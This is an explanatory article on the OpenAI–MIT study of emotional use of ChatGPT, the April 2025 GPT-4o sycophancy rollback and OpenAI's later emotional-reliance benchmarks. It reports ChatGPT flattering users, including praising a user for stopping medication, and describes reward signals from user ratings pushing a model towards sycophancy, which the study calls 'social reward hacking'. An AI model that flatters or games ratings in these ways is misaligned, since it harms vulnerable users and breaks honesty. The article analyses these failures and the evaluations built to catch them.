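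Two shorter experiments in the same paper support the finding. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to a five-minute text conversation about an emotional experience, either with an AI or with a human stranger. Of those who talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. People might have been less likely to choose an AI if they had talked to a friend instead of a stranger.

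These findings don't contradict the October 2025 analysis. It found that the assigned topics had no significant effect on four outcomes, but preference was not one of them. Someone can decide that ChatGPT is a good listener and still see friends as often as before. After the month, about three-quarters of participants still said they would choose a human. A change in preference could be an early step towards displacement, if displacement occurs, but Shi and colleagues recorded only whom people said they would choose, not whom they turned to after the trial ended.

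## How the study is used in accounts of the April 2025 sycophancy rollback

OpenAI and MIT published their study on 21 March 2025. Five weeks later OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter people and agree with them at the expense of honesty or their interests. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI did not name the study in its two public explanations, and Georgetown University's law school did not name it in a detailed policy brief on the rollback. The study seems relevant because it concerns the same company, the same model and people who rely on a chatbot emotionally.

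### The update and OpenAI's explanations

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April, the date usually given for it. Users soon reported alarming replies, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes several of them. ChatGPT praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick". When a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

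By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and too little thought to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It acknowledged that sycophantic replies can cause distress, but did not mention emotional reliance. In *2nd May 2025* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison recalled criticising this account as "relatively thin" and welcomed the much fuller one that followed.

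OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May 2025. To train an update, OpenAI has the model write responses to prompts, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

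OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave the signals, but an invented example shows how this can happen. If an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9, the honest reply ranks higher on the main signal alone. When the two signals count equally, the flattering reply averages 0.75 and the honest one 0.65, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though the main signal is unchanged.

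Before release, the update's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

In its 2 May explanation, OpenAI lists "emotional over-reliance" among the safety concerns that sycophantic behaviour can raise, and admits that its research on "mirroring and emotional reliance" had not yet become part of the deployment process. OpenAI does not mention the study or MIT, but the research it describes very probably included the MIT collaboration, because the study's affective classifiers (automated labels for emotional cues) cover both mirroring by the model and signs of dependence in users.

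### Where the study does appear

Georgetown Law's brief cites research showing that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, but it cites nothing from the OpenAI–MIT project. The omission is reasonable because the brief concerns a model that told people what they wanted to hear, and the study did not measure sycophancy.

MIT Media Lab's list of press coverage includes an article about how OpenAI's "push for broader appeal raised safety concerns". The lab therefore counts the article as coverage of its work, but the one-line entry doesn't show that the study supports any claim about the April update.

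Briefly's *The Emotional Implications of the AI Risk Report 2026*, an aggregator's extract from an article that warns about AI more generally, is a clearer case of misuse. It credits the OpenAI and MIT researchers with finding that about 0.15% of users, "roughly 490,000 vulnerable individuals" a week, show increasing emotional dependency. The study contains no such estimate. The percentage matches one that OpenAI published seven months later, using a different method, for users who showed possible signs of heightened attachment in a given week. A weekly snapshot cannot show that anyone's dependency is increasing. The headcount is also odd, because 490,000 is 0.15% of about 327 million people, and ChatGPT already had over 400 million weekly users when the study came out.

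According to the same extract, people with stronger attachment tendencies, and those who saw the AI as a potential friend, had worse outcomes from extended daily use. This finding does come from the study, but the extract omits the two teams' warning, in their March announcement, that they could not establish causation for such personal factors.

None of these accounts relies on the March finding that voice modes were associated with better well-being in brief use and worse outcomes in prolonged daily use. The revised trial paper dropped that result, but OpenAI's announcement of the study still included it eight months later, in June 2026.

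### What OpenAI knew before the release

Georgetown Law ends its brief with open questions, including what OpenAI knew about sycophancy risks before 25 April and what its internal research showed. The study gives part of an answer, and a critic could use it to make a fairly strong case against OpenAI.

The case starts with the study's introduction, where Phang and colleagues describe "social reward hacking", in which an AI exploits human social cues to raise its ratings from users. They give sycophancy and mirroring as examples, and cite a paper by Williams and colleagues on the manipulation and deception that arise when developers optimise language models for user feedback. Five weeks after the study came out, OpenAI released a model it had trained on additional user feedback, so OpenAI researchers had described the general mechanism in print before the company encountered it.

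OpenAI also had evidence from Phang and colleagues that very high usage went with more signs of dependence, both on the platform and in the trial. This is relevant to how OpenAI judged the update, because it looks at usage patterns as well as ratings when it tries a new model on a small group of users, and a rise in use is not clearly a good sign if heavy use can accompany dependence.

OpenAI wrote on 2 May that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. More than 40% of respondents to its own November 2024 survey had said that ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations, which might have given the company reason to make such use a primary focus. The press had reported concerns about the emotional effects of ChatGPT before that survey, as in *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* (August 2024).

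The study's classifiers had already detected a difference between the trial's engaging and neutral voices, so OpenAI could have run them on conversations with the old and new versions of GPT-4o before the release.

The people who shaped ChatGPT's personality also knew about the research. Phang and colleagues thank Joanne Jang for discussion and feedback, and Georgetown Law identifies Jang as OpenAI's head of model behavior. After the rollback, Jang wrote on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. The acknowledgement doesn't show which findings Jang saw or when, but it is strong evidence that the researchers had contact with those who shaped ChatGPT's personality.

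The study measured emotional cues, loneliness and dependence. It did not test sycophancy, which its introduction named as a risk that others had described. The researchers collected their data before the April update existed, so they could not have learned how it would behave. They also found only an association between usage and harm.

The engaging voice was the closest the trial came to testing a more ingratiating model. In the March announcement, OpenAI and MIT stressed that it had not led to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. Someone at OpenAI who consulted the study in April for guidance on a warmer personality might well have been reassured. But the trial provided no evidence about a model that applauds a person for stopping their medication.

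The classifiers would probably have missed much of the problem too. The specific classifiers run only if a broad one is triggered, and praise for a terrible business plan often wouldn't trigger one. Flattery can also be disastrous without including a pet name or an expression of affection. The classifiers might have done better on conversations with people in distress, where the update's effects were most worrying.

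The study did not predict the April failure, but it supports the narrower criticism that OpenAI was seriously researching emotional reliance while leaving it out of release decisions. OpenAI has admitted this. Its decision to override the testers who had noticed something wrong is easier to criticise, even without the study.

### OpenAI's later tests for emotional reliance

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. Tests for emotional reliance took longer. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5, launched in August 2025, had shown meaningful improvements in avoiding unhealthy reliance. But the company did not yet have the benchmark it now uses to check this before a release.

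OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, announced a benchmark that tests for replies that break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment, such as attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of real relationships or obligations. OpenAI made the benchmark part of standard safety testing for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores of 0.507 for the 15 August model and 0.976 for the version released on 3 October, where 1 means that no reply broke the rules.

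That jump is larger than the change people would have noticed, because OpenAI deliberately built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which puts the older model at a disadvantage. Clinicians found a smaller improvement, with the newer model giving 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about reliance. OpenAI estimated that such answers fell by 80% in real traffic relative to the August model. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the sensitive topics they rated.

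In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment. It cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that detecting them means accepting some false alarms.

OpenAI did not make the new test a strict barrier to release. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which OpenAI published that November, reports that both models scored slightly worse on emotional reliance than the ones they replaced. OpenAI released them and said it was investigating. It had some grounds for releasing them, since the Instant model scored better than the August version of GPT-5, and the Thinking model did better than its predecessor in early measurements on real users. OpenAI later reported higher scores for GPT-5.2, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's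 GPT-5.2 release*.

By August 2026 OpenAI was also using simulated users who hold long conversations with the model and try to draw out bad replies. Instead of grading only the last reply, it grades every message the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives these scores for emotional reliance:

| Model | Share of messages within the rules |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.965 |
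| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.961 |

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference on this test between GPT-5.6 Sol and the June model it replaced, but small differences per reply can matter in a long conversation. If each reply failed independently, a twenty-reply conversation would have at least one failure about 20% of the time at a score of 0.989, and about 55% of the time at 0.961. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both figures lower. OpenAI also warns that these hard cases do not represent ordinary use, and it saw no increase in bad replies about emotional reliance when it tried the new model on real users.

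A separate set of tests covers users under 18, for whom OpenAI sets stricter limits. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 on emotional reliance, compared with 0.937 for the June model, and the difference was again not significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both the simulated conversations and the under-18 tests.

OpenAI does not credit the MIT study by name for any of this. In October 2025 it wrote that its guide to emotional reliance built on "our prior work", which may well mean the study, but it does not mention the study in its descriptions of the 2026 tests. The long simulated conversations partly follow Phang and colleagues' recommendation to look beyond single exchanges. But the researchers also asked whether any measure taken from conversations could predict how people fare in the long run. OpenAI's tests grade ChatGPT's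 replies against the company's own rules, and the published scores do not show whether people who talk to a higher-scoring model become less dependent on it.
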